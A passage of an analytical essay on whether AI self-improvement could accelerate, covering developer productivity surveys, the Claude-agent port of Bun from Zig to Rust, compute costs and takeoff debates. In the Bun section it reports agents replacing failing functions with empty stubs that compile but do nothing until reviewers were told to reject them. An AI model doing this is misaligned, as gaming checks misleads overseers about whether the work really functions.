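Surveys avoid the problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. It asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but this adds very little value if the display hardly matters to her project.

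The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value is the more useful measure for the complexity objection, because a company that produces three times as much code doesn't necessarily get three times as much value from it.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents have to imagine how last month would have gone without AI, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about this by 39 percentage points on tasks they had just finished. The survey also asked people to look back, and the median respondent put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. The first trial was under way that month, and AI was slowing its developers down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so it doesn't contradict the trial, but the gap is a reason to suspect that respondents overestimate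 their gains.

The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say that, without AI, their work that month would have been worth half as much, but METR asked about both and got noticeably different medians.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate, although AI may simply be less suited to their work. Seven people answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

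The sample may be unrepresentative too. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, though its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. Those who replied to the emails may be unusually interested in AI. Respondents do seem to believe their own answers. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but METR considers this weak evidence because employers receive most of the benefit.

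These errors matter because Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reported gains to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop. Respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, a rise of 54%. That rise is correct if they exaggerated by the same factor in both years, but too high if they exaggerated more in 2026 because AI had become more impressive. For March 2027 they forecast a gain of 2.5 times, which would be a rise of only 25%.

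### Changes accepted and products released

Pull requests record what developers submit without relying on anyone's memory. Most teams use them to propose changes, which colleagues review before merging into the shared program. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues reported on 802 developers whose pull requests reached 2.09 times their baseline. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, as did the share that the team later undid.

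A team that used to merge nine out of ten pull requests now merges about 19 out of 21. This counts against the simplest version of the complexity objection, in which AI floods a project with code it can't use. Reviewers apparently didn't become a bottleneck, or at least not one that showed up in the merge rate.

They may have managed this by working harder, using AI to help with reviewing, or reading each change less carefully, and the merge rate can't show which. The revert rate is only a partial check on the last possibility, because teams often fix a fault with another pull request instead of reverting the first. The fault and its fix would then count as two merged pull requests, although the program is no better than before. Counting pull requests also gives a one-line change the same weight as a month's work.

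Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but product releases by only 30%. This is much closer to what Brooks would have predicted, because developers who code faster still have to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

A rough calculation shows how much of the work that would have to be. Let *s* be the share of the work behind a release that consists of writing code, and suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then become

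$$\frac{1}{1-s+s/2.8}$$

times as frequent. For this to equal 1.3, *s* must be about 0.36. If coding then became instantaneous, releases would be only 1.56 times as frequent as they were without AI. The 180% is the top of a range, so the true share may be larger, and the limit with it.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of progress. If AI doubles the output of a team that releases a new version every month, the team will still release 12 versions a year, but each will contain more. Developers may also use AI for experiments or private tools that they never meant to release. Nor does the count show which step is slowing releases. He and colleagues' flat merge rate suggests that the delay may come after a change is merged, such as in testing the whole system and deciding whether it is ready, but this is a guess because the two studies cover different developers.

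AI companies usually publish a less informative figure, the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share is unusually high. METR put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4% of all commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in early 2026.

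Claude's 80% share of merged code could reflect very different productivity gains. If Anthropic's staff write as much code as before and Claude adds four times that amount, the company merges five times as much code as before. If Claude writes what the staff would otherwise have written, the company merges no more than before, though the staff have time for other things. People also choose most of the projects, and AI may use more lines than a person would to do the same job.

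A single project can distort such a figure. On 14 May 2026, developers at a software project owned by Anthropic merged just over a million lines of code that Claude had written in 11 days. If Anthropic included that project in its May total, a good part of the 80% could be a translation of existing code.

### The Bun port

The project was Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes tools for building and testing JavaScript software. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, joined Anthropic when the company bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust.

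Bun had persistent memory problems. In Zig, programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory a program uses. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if it releases the same piece twice, it may crash. Rust does most of this automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that mishandle memory. But Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner thought that translating it by hand would take three engineers who knew it well about a year. They couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that time, so he would never have done it.

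He first spent three hours with Claude on a guide to how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

The first full attempt went badly within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some of them ran commands that set aside or erased others' work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy. This is the coordination problem Brooks described in human teams, but it took much less time to fix.

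The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked at first. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a piece for his Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, Gergely says the writing took about two days. Most of the other nine days were spent getting the program to compile and pass its tests. After Sumner rearranged the code into smaller parts, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. Some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile but do nothing, until he changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such replacements.

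On 14 May the new version passed all of Bun's tests, which make over a million checks on each of the main operating systems. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Sumner estimated that the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand, and it took one engineer about one thirty-third of that time. Sumner works for the company that sells the model, so outside evidence is useful. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer in July and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun. The cloud company Prisma tested both versions for a memory leak it had encountered. The Zig version exceeded 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the Rust version never used more than about 118 megabytes in 4,096 repetitions.

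Claude rewrote Bun, a large piece of the software that Claude Code runs on. This is close to what Lanier doubted a neural network would ever do, though Bun isn't an operating system and a person directed the work.

The port also shows a way around the bottleneck of human review. Nobody could read a million lines carefully in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he relied mainly on the tests and the reviewing agents, and spent his time checking that they were catching mistakes. When he found a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

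### Why a port is easier than a new design

Few software projects are as well suited to this method. The agents could check the old program to work out what the new one should do. Sumner kept the same overall structure, so the agents could translate most files separately. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, and ran unchanged on both versions of Bun. People had done most of what Brooks calls the essential work years earlier.

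Gergely thinks repeating this requires an engineer who knows the code very well, a reliable test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will go. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who found that Fable worked best on hard, focused tasks with a clear measure of success.

Some of the work of improving AI is like this. For example, a company that wants to train models on a new kind of chip has to rewrite a lot of software, but it already knows how that software should behave and can use the old version to supply the tests. The Bun port is good evidence that this work has become much faster. Designing a new training method is different, because there is no earlier program to imitate and the company can't write tests for a result it doesn't know. Agents faced the same difficulty when Kirgis and colleagues gave them unpublished research questions. They did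 all the engineering but made poor choices about what to build.

### Maintenance over many changes

Code that works can still be hard to change later, and the most widely quoted scores for coding agents don't measure this. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests on its solution. The model makes one change to code that people have kept in order. A clumsy change still gets full marks if it passes the tests, and no later task builds on it.

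The scores are unreliable even when each task is a single change. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and prior exposure raises it, so the score could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

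Small differences in success rate on isolated fixes can become large ones in maintenance. If an agent has a 95% chance of making each change without breaking anything, it has an 8% chance of making 50 changes in a row without a fault. At 99%, the chance is 61%. Real projects can survive faults because someone notices and repairs them, so the outcome depends on how many faults there are, how soon they are found, and whether the repairs cause new ones. Measuring this requires following one program through many changes, each starting from the code left by the last.

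By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions in Bun, meaning things that had worked before the port but not after, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, the Zig version ran a step inside the check that the step had succeeded. Rust omits checks of that kind from release builds, so it omitted the step too. The fault therefore didn't appear in the build developers use for testing, only in the one released to users.

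Another regression came from a shortcut. An agent had to set the size of a block of memory, so it put in a small number as a placeholder and left a note that a later stage of the work would replace it, but that never happened. As a result, the number of long filenames that Bun could track fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects went over the limit. Lanier complained about this sort of technical debt in human programmers, and here it caused trouble in less than two months.

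More faults appeared once more people used the program. Bun 1.4, the first stable release written in Rust, came out over the summer. Bun 1.4.1 followed on 4 September and fixed 202 issues, at least 14 of which the developers described as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a standard command for deleting a folder and its contents stopped working. The developers don't say how many of the regressions came from the port. Version 1.4 also added many features and changed much of Bun's behaviour to match Node.js, an older program that does the same job, so the port may have caused only a few.

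The next day, Bun 1.4.2 fixed two more regressions, at least one of which 1.4.1 had introduced. One known new fault from 202 repairs is far below both Brooks's estimate of 20–50% and the rate at which repairs would never end. One day is too short to find most of the new faults, but even another 40 would only have brought Bun to the bottom of Brooks's range.

By July, the ported version under development had also fixed 128 bugs from the last release written in Zig. When one process built the same project 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one about 0.6. Sumner's team had tried to fix memory leaks of this kind in Zig but hadn't felt confident enough to merge the result. In this case AI made a large program easier to maintain, the opposite of what the complexity objection predicts.

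Bun is a favourable case, though, and only a few months have passed. The new version kept the structure people had designed, and Sumner says anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust. Agents that choose the structure themselves, and then add to it for years, could still produce a program that neither agents nor people can easily change.

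## Money, chips and electricity

Developing the model that translated Bun cost far more than the translation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing power for one frontier training run costs about $500 million, and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. If costs keep rising like this, companies could run short of the money, chips or electricity needed to keep the self-improvement loop going.

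### Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI project could suddenly race ahead of everyone else. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). Hanson thought such a lead was unlikely because he believed improvement comes from many contributors across an economy, who trade and copy one another's ideas. He argued that a project that gets better at writing its own software still depends on the others for most of what it uses, so it probably won't outgrow them.

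Hanson drew his evidence from history. He thought that farming began once people had accumulated enough knowledge of plants and animals to live in one place. He guessed that industry began when the economy became large and dense enough to support networks of specialists. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before that, but was not much use by itself. He concluded that an AI able to rewrite itself might still lack the wisdom to make useful changes.

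Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in how quickly better designs appear, so production and population were the wrong things to measure. In his example, a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy, hunts 20% better and replaces the old kind. Because the supply of rabbits is limited, the number of wolves then falls. He also thought that history had few examples of a process improving itself. Evolution can produce a better amoeba without changing how evolution works, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would also change the designer.

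Hanson asked what data could support this theory if the historical record couldn't. Yudkowsky answered that he needed less precision than Hanson supposed, because he only wanted to know whether growth would fall in the narrow range that produces a gradual takeoff. But it isn't obvious that the range is narrow, since even an accelerating feedback loop can take many years to produce dramatic progress.

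Yudkowsky's own account of farming also supports Hanson more than Yudkowsky seems to have noticed. He thought farming mattered for innovation because it led to a hundred times as many people, and to food surpluses that could support specialists. Higher output therefore made more minds possible, much as AI revenue pays for more chips.

Events since 2008 have supported Hanson's views in some ways and not in others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that he admired Cyc, a project in which people entered knowledge into a computer by hand. Language models instead got their knowledge by training on text. But AI companies depend on a worldwide network of specialists for their chips and electricity, as Hanson's view would suggest. It is unclear how much they would still need from that network once AI could do the research.

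### How better AI pays for more chips

In the economic loop, better AI brings a company more money from customers or investors. The company spends the money on chips and on the buildings and electricity they need. It uses the extra computing power to train larger models, test more ideas and run more AI researchers, all of which lead to better AI.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can describe either one company or the whole economy. For companies, it is already happening. They cite an estimate that revenue has roughly tripled each year. The evidence for the whole economy is much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years.

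A company can also build much better AI without earning much from it. During the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned that either Warren Buffett or his business partner Charles Munger had said he hated hearing about new technology in some industries, because every firm has to buy it to keep up, competition then forces prices down, and customers get all the benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, who asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers suggest that the benefit to users is substantially larger than the companies' revenue, and AI companies can only spend the revenue on chips.

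So far, investors have funded most of the companies' spending. This speeds up the loop, because a company can buy chips before it has earned the money from customers. It also makes the loop more fragile, because investors may stop investing even while AI is improving.

Investors may also see little evidence of progress until late in the process. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although people can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, and the dramatic change comes in the year it rises from 66 to 200. Steady progress could therefore bring in very little revenue for years, and a company might need investors willing to wait.

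### Combining the research and economic loops

In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes explosive if the economic and research loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this, which becomes fairly simple when research effort is a single quantity:

$$r\,a\,e \;+\; y\,t \;+\; r\,a\,y\,s \;>\; 1$$

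Here *r* is the return to research, and the other letters are elasticities:

- *a* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.
- *e* is the effect of capability on research effort.
- *y* is the effect of capability on output, or on a company's budget.
- *t* is the effect of training compute and data on capability.
- *s* is the effect of experiment and inference compute on research effort.

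The first term is the research loop with a fixed supply of chips. The second is the economic loop, which works through larger training runs and more data. The third needs both loops, because money buys chips for research and that research produces better algorithms.

Suppose *r*, *a* and *t* are all 1, *e* is 0.6, *y* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.7. The three terms are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.21. With only the first term, the research loop, capability growth of 10% a year would generate enough research to support growth of 6%, then 3.6%, and so on towards zero. The second term alone would support 3%, then 0.9%. All three terms add up to 1.11, so 10% growth would support 11.1%, then 12.3%, and progress would accelerate. Without the third term, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

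The condition assumes that doubling the budget eventually doubles the stock of chips. That is reasonable for a single company, which can usually buy more chips without changing their price much, but less so when every AI company is trying to buy them at once.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the same model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for the combined loops to produce explosive growth, and that 8% would be enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other fields.

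The 13% figure comes from a version of the model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. This assumes, contrary to the weak-link objection, that the work left to people never holds up the rest. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, and say that if they exist, automation would have to keep spreading fast enough to offset them. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. Their simulation of growth without limit within six years also leaves out these bottlenecks.

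Earlier work suggests that automating production may matter even more than automating research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models and found that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. Fully automating chip production would mean automating the mines, factories, power stations and building sites as well as the AI companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) mentions a proposed measure of how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. AI that can only write software would score badly on this measure.

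### How long spending can keep growing

The economic loop is also limited by how much money the world can spend. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times and reported by Tom's Hardware. The table shows what would happen if spending kept growing at that rate.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
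|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion |
| 2031 | $12.6 trillion |

The total for 2031 is roughly a tenth of current annual world output, and by 2035 it would be about as large as that output. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls $5 trillion a year on AI chips "a rather high amount", roughly equal to current worldwide spending on IT. So 77% growth can't last another ten years unless the world economy starts to grow extraordinarily fast.

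It could stop much sooner. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* describes JP Morgan's projection that data centres will need about $700 billion of funding in 2026 and over $1.4 trillion in 2030. That is growth of only about 19% a year, yet the 2030 figure is more than capital markets can currently provide. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects much faster growth, with the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", which is close to the figures in the table.

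Whether investors will pay depends on what they expect in return. A paper co-written by the investor Jonathan Wachter estimates that AI investment breaks even only if productivity soon rises about 2.7-fold. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom the paper cites, expects AI to add only about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over ten years. If Acemoglu is right, much of the money has been wasted, and investors are unlikely to provide several times more. The size of the investment shows some people expect a boom, but it isn't independent evidence that one will come.

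Storm, an economist who expects the AI spending boom to end badly, argued in December 2025 that enthusiasm for it would collapse soon. The companies have since planned to spend much more, so he was at best too early. But his argument is about whether they will ever earn the money back, which another year of spending can't settle. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point more neutrally, noting that exponential growth in computing power will continue only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

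Chips also wear out or become obsolete. The investor Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Willison in July 2025, estimated that spending on AI data centres as a share of GDP was then about 20% of railway spending at its peak. But railways can last a century, while data centres need new hardware frequently. If chips last five years, a company that spends the same amount every year will eventually spend all of it on replacements. Its computing power will then grow only as fast as the chips improve.

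Progress wouldn't stop when spending levelled off, because each dollar buys more computing power over time. Suppose it buys 40% more every year. If spending grows at 77% a year, the computing power a company buys each year doubles about every nine months. If spending is constant, it doubles about every two years. The economic loop would then add nothing further to that growth unless better AI also led to better chips.

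A successful loop might also raise the limit on spending. A tenth of world output is an enormous sum partly because the world economy normally grows by a few percent a year, and explosive growth would change this. But some investors would have to buy the chips and accept the risk before the chips could contribute to that growth.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a shortage of computing power would delay progress. In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and better algorithms come only from experiments. If experiment compute grows as fast as training compute, then

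$$g_{\text{horizon}} = k\,(1+r)\,g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each *g* is a growth rate and *k* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of time horizons. It slows progress directly, by making training runs smaller, and indirectly, by leaving researchers with fewer experiments.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had predicted a milder effect, because companies short of computing power might put more effort into algorithms. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, that effort can't make up for the shortage, because better algorithms also need computing power.

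For the equation to be useful, *k* has to stay roughly constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members were trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing power. A single value of *k* for both families fitted the data fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, but the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The fit improved after adjusting for these models having too little training data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive.

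In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, growth in computing power slows after about 2028. In a projection based on those forecasts, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. It would reach 80% seven years later than the trend suggests.

The second delay is longer because more of the progress happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for the first three doublings and every 14 months after that. A milestone four doublings away arrives seven months late, but one ten doublings away arrives 49 months late.

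These dates are probably too late. Whitfill and colleagues started from a trend of time horizons doubling every seven months, but since 2023 they have doubled much faster. The relationship between compute and progress could still hold, with every date moved earlier.

The model may also exaggerate the effect of slower compute growth because it leaves out researchers. In an extended version, research depends on both labour and computing power. If the two matter equally and had been growing at the same rate, and *r* is 1, halving only the growth in computing power slows the growth of time horizons by 37.5% instead of 50%. Labour might grow much faster if AI systems provided it, which would offset more of the loss.

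That possibility is the software intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and colleagues rule out by assumption. Their forecast is therefore about what happens if computing power is the bottleneck, and can't be used as evidence that it is.

### Memory, power and planning permission

Companies with enough money still have to wait for someone to make the chips and connect them to a power supply. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data very quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had already found buyers for all the memory it could make in 2026. A new factory takes years to build. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and, in late 2025, expected its first output in mid-2027.

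Getting power can take just as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. JP Morgan projects 122 gigawatts of new data centres between 2026 and 2030, at a cost of $5–7 trillion. Running them all at full capacity would take about a quarter as much electricity as the United States now uses.

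Some companies have avoided the wait for a grid connection. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it took 122 days in 2024 to build the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis. It used an existing factory building and brought in gas turbines to generate electricity. Other companies can build this quickly only if they can also find turbines and suitable buildings. In late 2025, the turbine maker GE Vernova said it had sold nearly all of its production through 2028.

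Local residents can also hold up projects by opposing planning permission. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centres in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. About $46 billion of these projects were delayed rather than blocked, and may still go ahead.

These limits have not stopped growth so far. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson and colleagues, cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Investment has gone into making chips as well as using them. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, reports that AI-related investment has made up a growing share of US GDP since 2022, at first because of new chip factories and later because of data centres.

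Long construction times slow the economic loop but don't necessarily stop it. Even if every factory takes four years to build, growth can accelerate as long as each generation of factories is large enough to support a bigger one.

Because of these delays, the economic loop contributes little to a very fast explosion. If automated research compressed several years of software progress into one, a memory-chip factory begun at the start would still be under construction when the year ended. Existing factories could make some better chip designs sooner, but testing and manufacturing a new design also takes time. Cunningham and colleagues focus on the research loop in their calculations partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

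### Falling prices and rising costs

Despite all this spending, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (November 2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about five- to tenfold a year. To try to isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at open models, where competition should keep profits low, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. This supports Eth and Davidson's suspicion that tenfold is too high for software alone.

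But the same study found that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models. Training the best model has also become more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows 4.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year, the cost of training the best model rises about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would go from $500 million to about $170 billion in five years.

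Both trends hold at once because one concerns a fixed level of performance and the other concerns the best available. If the price of an existing ability falls by a factor of five in a year, a company has to sell five times as much of it to earn the same revenue, and 15 times as much to triple its revenue. It can avoid this by selling new abilities at higher prices, but then it has to pay for the next, more expensive model.

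Falling prices help a company more if it uses its own AI for research, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. The number of researchers may not grow if the company keeps switching to larger models that cost more to run, although each researcher should then be better.

### Progress without new chips

The best reply to nearly all of this objection is that a software intelligence explosion would need no new chips. If better algorithms alone can keep the loop going, an AI company doesn't need another memory factory, another grid connection or another trillion dollars from investors. While the explosion lasted, the company would need little from Hanson's wider economy except electricity and spare parts.

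Companies also have a large stock of chips already, and they can change what they use it for. A company that used half its chips for research and half to serve customers could double its computing power for research by turning the customers away. It would need savings or patient investors to cover the lost revenue, but it might accept the loss for a few months if it expected to end up far ahead of its rivals.

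The reply works only if research can accelerate on those chips. If AI researchers can't make up for missing experiments with extra thought, or if better algorithms help only in larger training runs, the loop needs more computing power and all the problems of paying for it return. A large reserve of chips would postpone those problems, but a company that doubles its computing power for research by giving up customers can do so only once.

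Money and chips also matter before the loop begins. AI has approached the ability to automate research during a period of very rapid growth in computing power, and the *International AI Safety Report* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment if it doesn't produce revenue. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms, and people would still have to do much of the work of finding them. A shortage of money, memory or electricity in the next few years could therefore delay an intelligence explosion, even one that would need no new chips once it started.

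## How strong the loop is in 2026

Strength in one part of the self-improvement loop can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms might be hard to find, for example, but each one might make AI much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the parts together. With the stock of chips fixed, they conclude that progress accelerates by itself if

$$r\,e\,a>1$$

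Here *r* is the return to research, *e* is the effect of capability on research effort, and *a* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, as in their longer condition, which also covers money. The product of the three measures the strength of the loop.

### The value of one ECI point

Cunningham and colleagues set *r* to 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute had all roughly tripled each year. They get *a* from the scores that Epoch AI gives to models. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, or 4.5 points when it doubles. They assume that better algorithms help as much as the same increase in compute, and choose a scale on which *a* is 6.5 and *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. (A different scale would change both numbers but not their product.)

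They had almost no evidence about *e*, so they worked out how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Gaining one ECI point from better algorithms alone takes about 15% more efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort when *r* is 1. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point adds at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

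The effect so far seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Reaching 15% a point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

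In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and a first draft. It is useful mainly because it replaces a vague question about intelligence explosions with something a company could measure, namely how much more research gets done with a slightly better model.

### Why fourfold is probably too high

The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 Anthropic employees asked in March 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the real gain is a bit lower. Developers have misjudged their own gains badly before, and METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

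Even an accurate answer would overstate the gain in research effort, because research depends on computing power as well as staff. If the two matter equally, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort. Each ECI point then adds about 4%, and the strength of the loop falls to 0.28.

The calibration also combines figures for two models. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, but the 16-point lead is Opus 4.8's. If Mythos Preview is more capable, each point was worth less than the calibration implies.

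Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports but have other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research as a whole. He concluded that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, provided that the code is as good as before and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues disagree. If the true gain was exactly twofold, the strength of the loop is 0.28 if staff are the only input to research, and 0.14 if computing power counts equally.

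Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate *e* without measuring productivity. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference suggests that a one-point gain in ECI is worth as much as 15–30% more inference compute. *e* is that percentage multiplied by the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers. If the share is a fifth, each point adds only 3–6% to research effort. To reach the threshold, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on inference if the percentage is 30%, and essentially all of it if the percentage is 15%.

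This method probably gives too low an answer, because it treats a better model as more copies of the old one, and some problems can't be solved by any number of copies. Companies also don't publish the share they spend on inference, which is changing quickly. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used by coding agents suggests that *e* was tiny not long ago and has been growing.

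### How the answer depends on *r*

The return to research is uncertain enough to change the conclusion. The table shows the strength of the loop if research effort quadrupled over the 16 points, as in the calibration, and if it only doubled.

| *r* | Research effort each ECI point must add | Strength if effort rose fourfold | Strength if effort doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
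| 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 1.9 | 8% | 1.07 | 0.54 |

At *r* = 1.9, about the value that Ho and Whitfill found for language models, a fourfold gain would have been just enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Someone who accepts that value must assume the fourfold figure is exaggerated to conclude that the loop was still too weak. That is a fairly safe assumption, but it leaves a much smaller margin than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests.

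Even a small error in *r* could change the conclusion. With research effort tripling each year, *r* is 1 only if algorithmic efficiency also triples. Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of efficiency growth, which would put *r* at 0.8 (2.5-fold a year), 1.1 (3.5-fold) or 2.1 (tenfold).

The value of *a* is also uncertain because it comes from the effect of training compute. If many algorithms help only in larger training runs, better algorithms on fixed chips will bring fewer points. If they bring half as many, each point has to add 31% to research effort instead of 15%.

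### Whether each point is worth more than the last

The 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI went from suggesting lines of code to running experiments. If the first 12 of the 16 points had added 4% each and the last four 26% each, the total gain would still be fourfold, but the most recent points would be well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is likely increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

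Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI is getting better at research itself. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

Self-reports have risen faster. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their gain at about twelvefold in October 2026, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled between those two models and *r* is 1, the loop was above the threshold as long as the newer model was less than 4.5 ECI points better. If computing power matters as much as staff, that limit falls to about 2.3 points.

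But these answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company.

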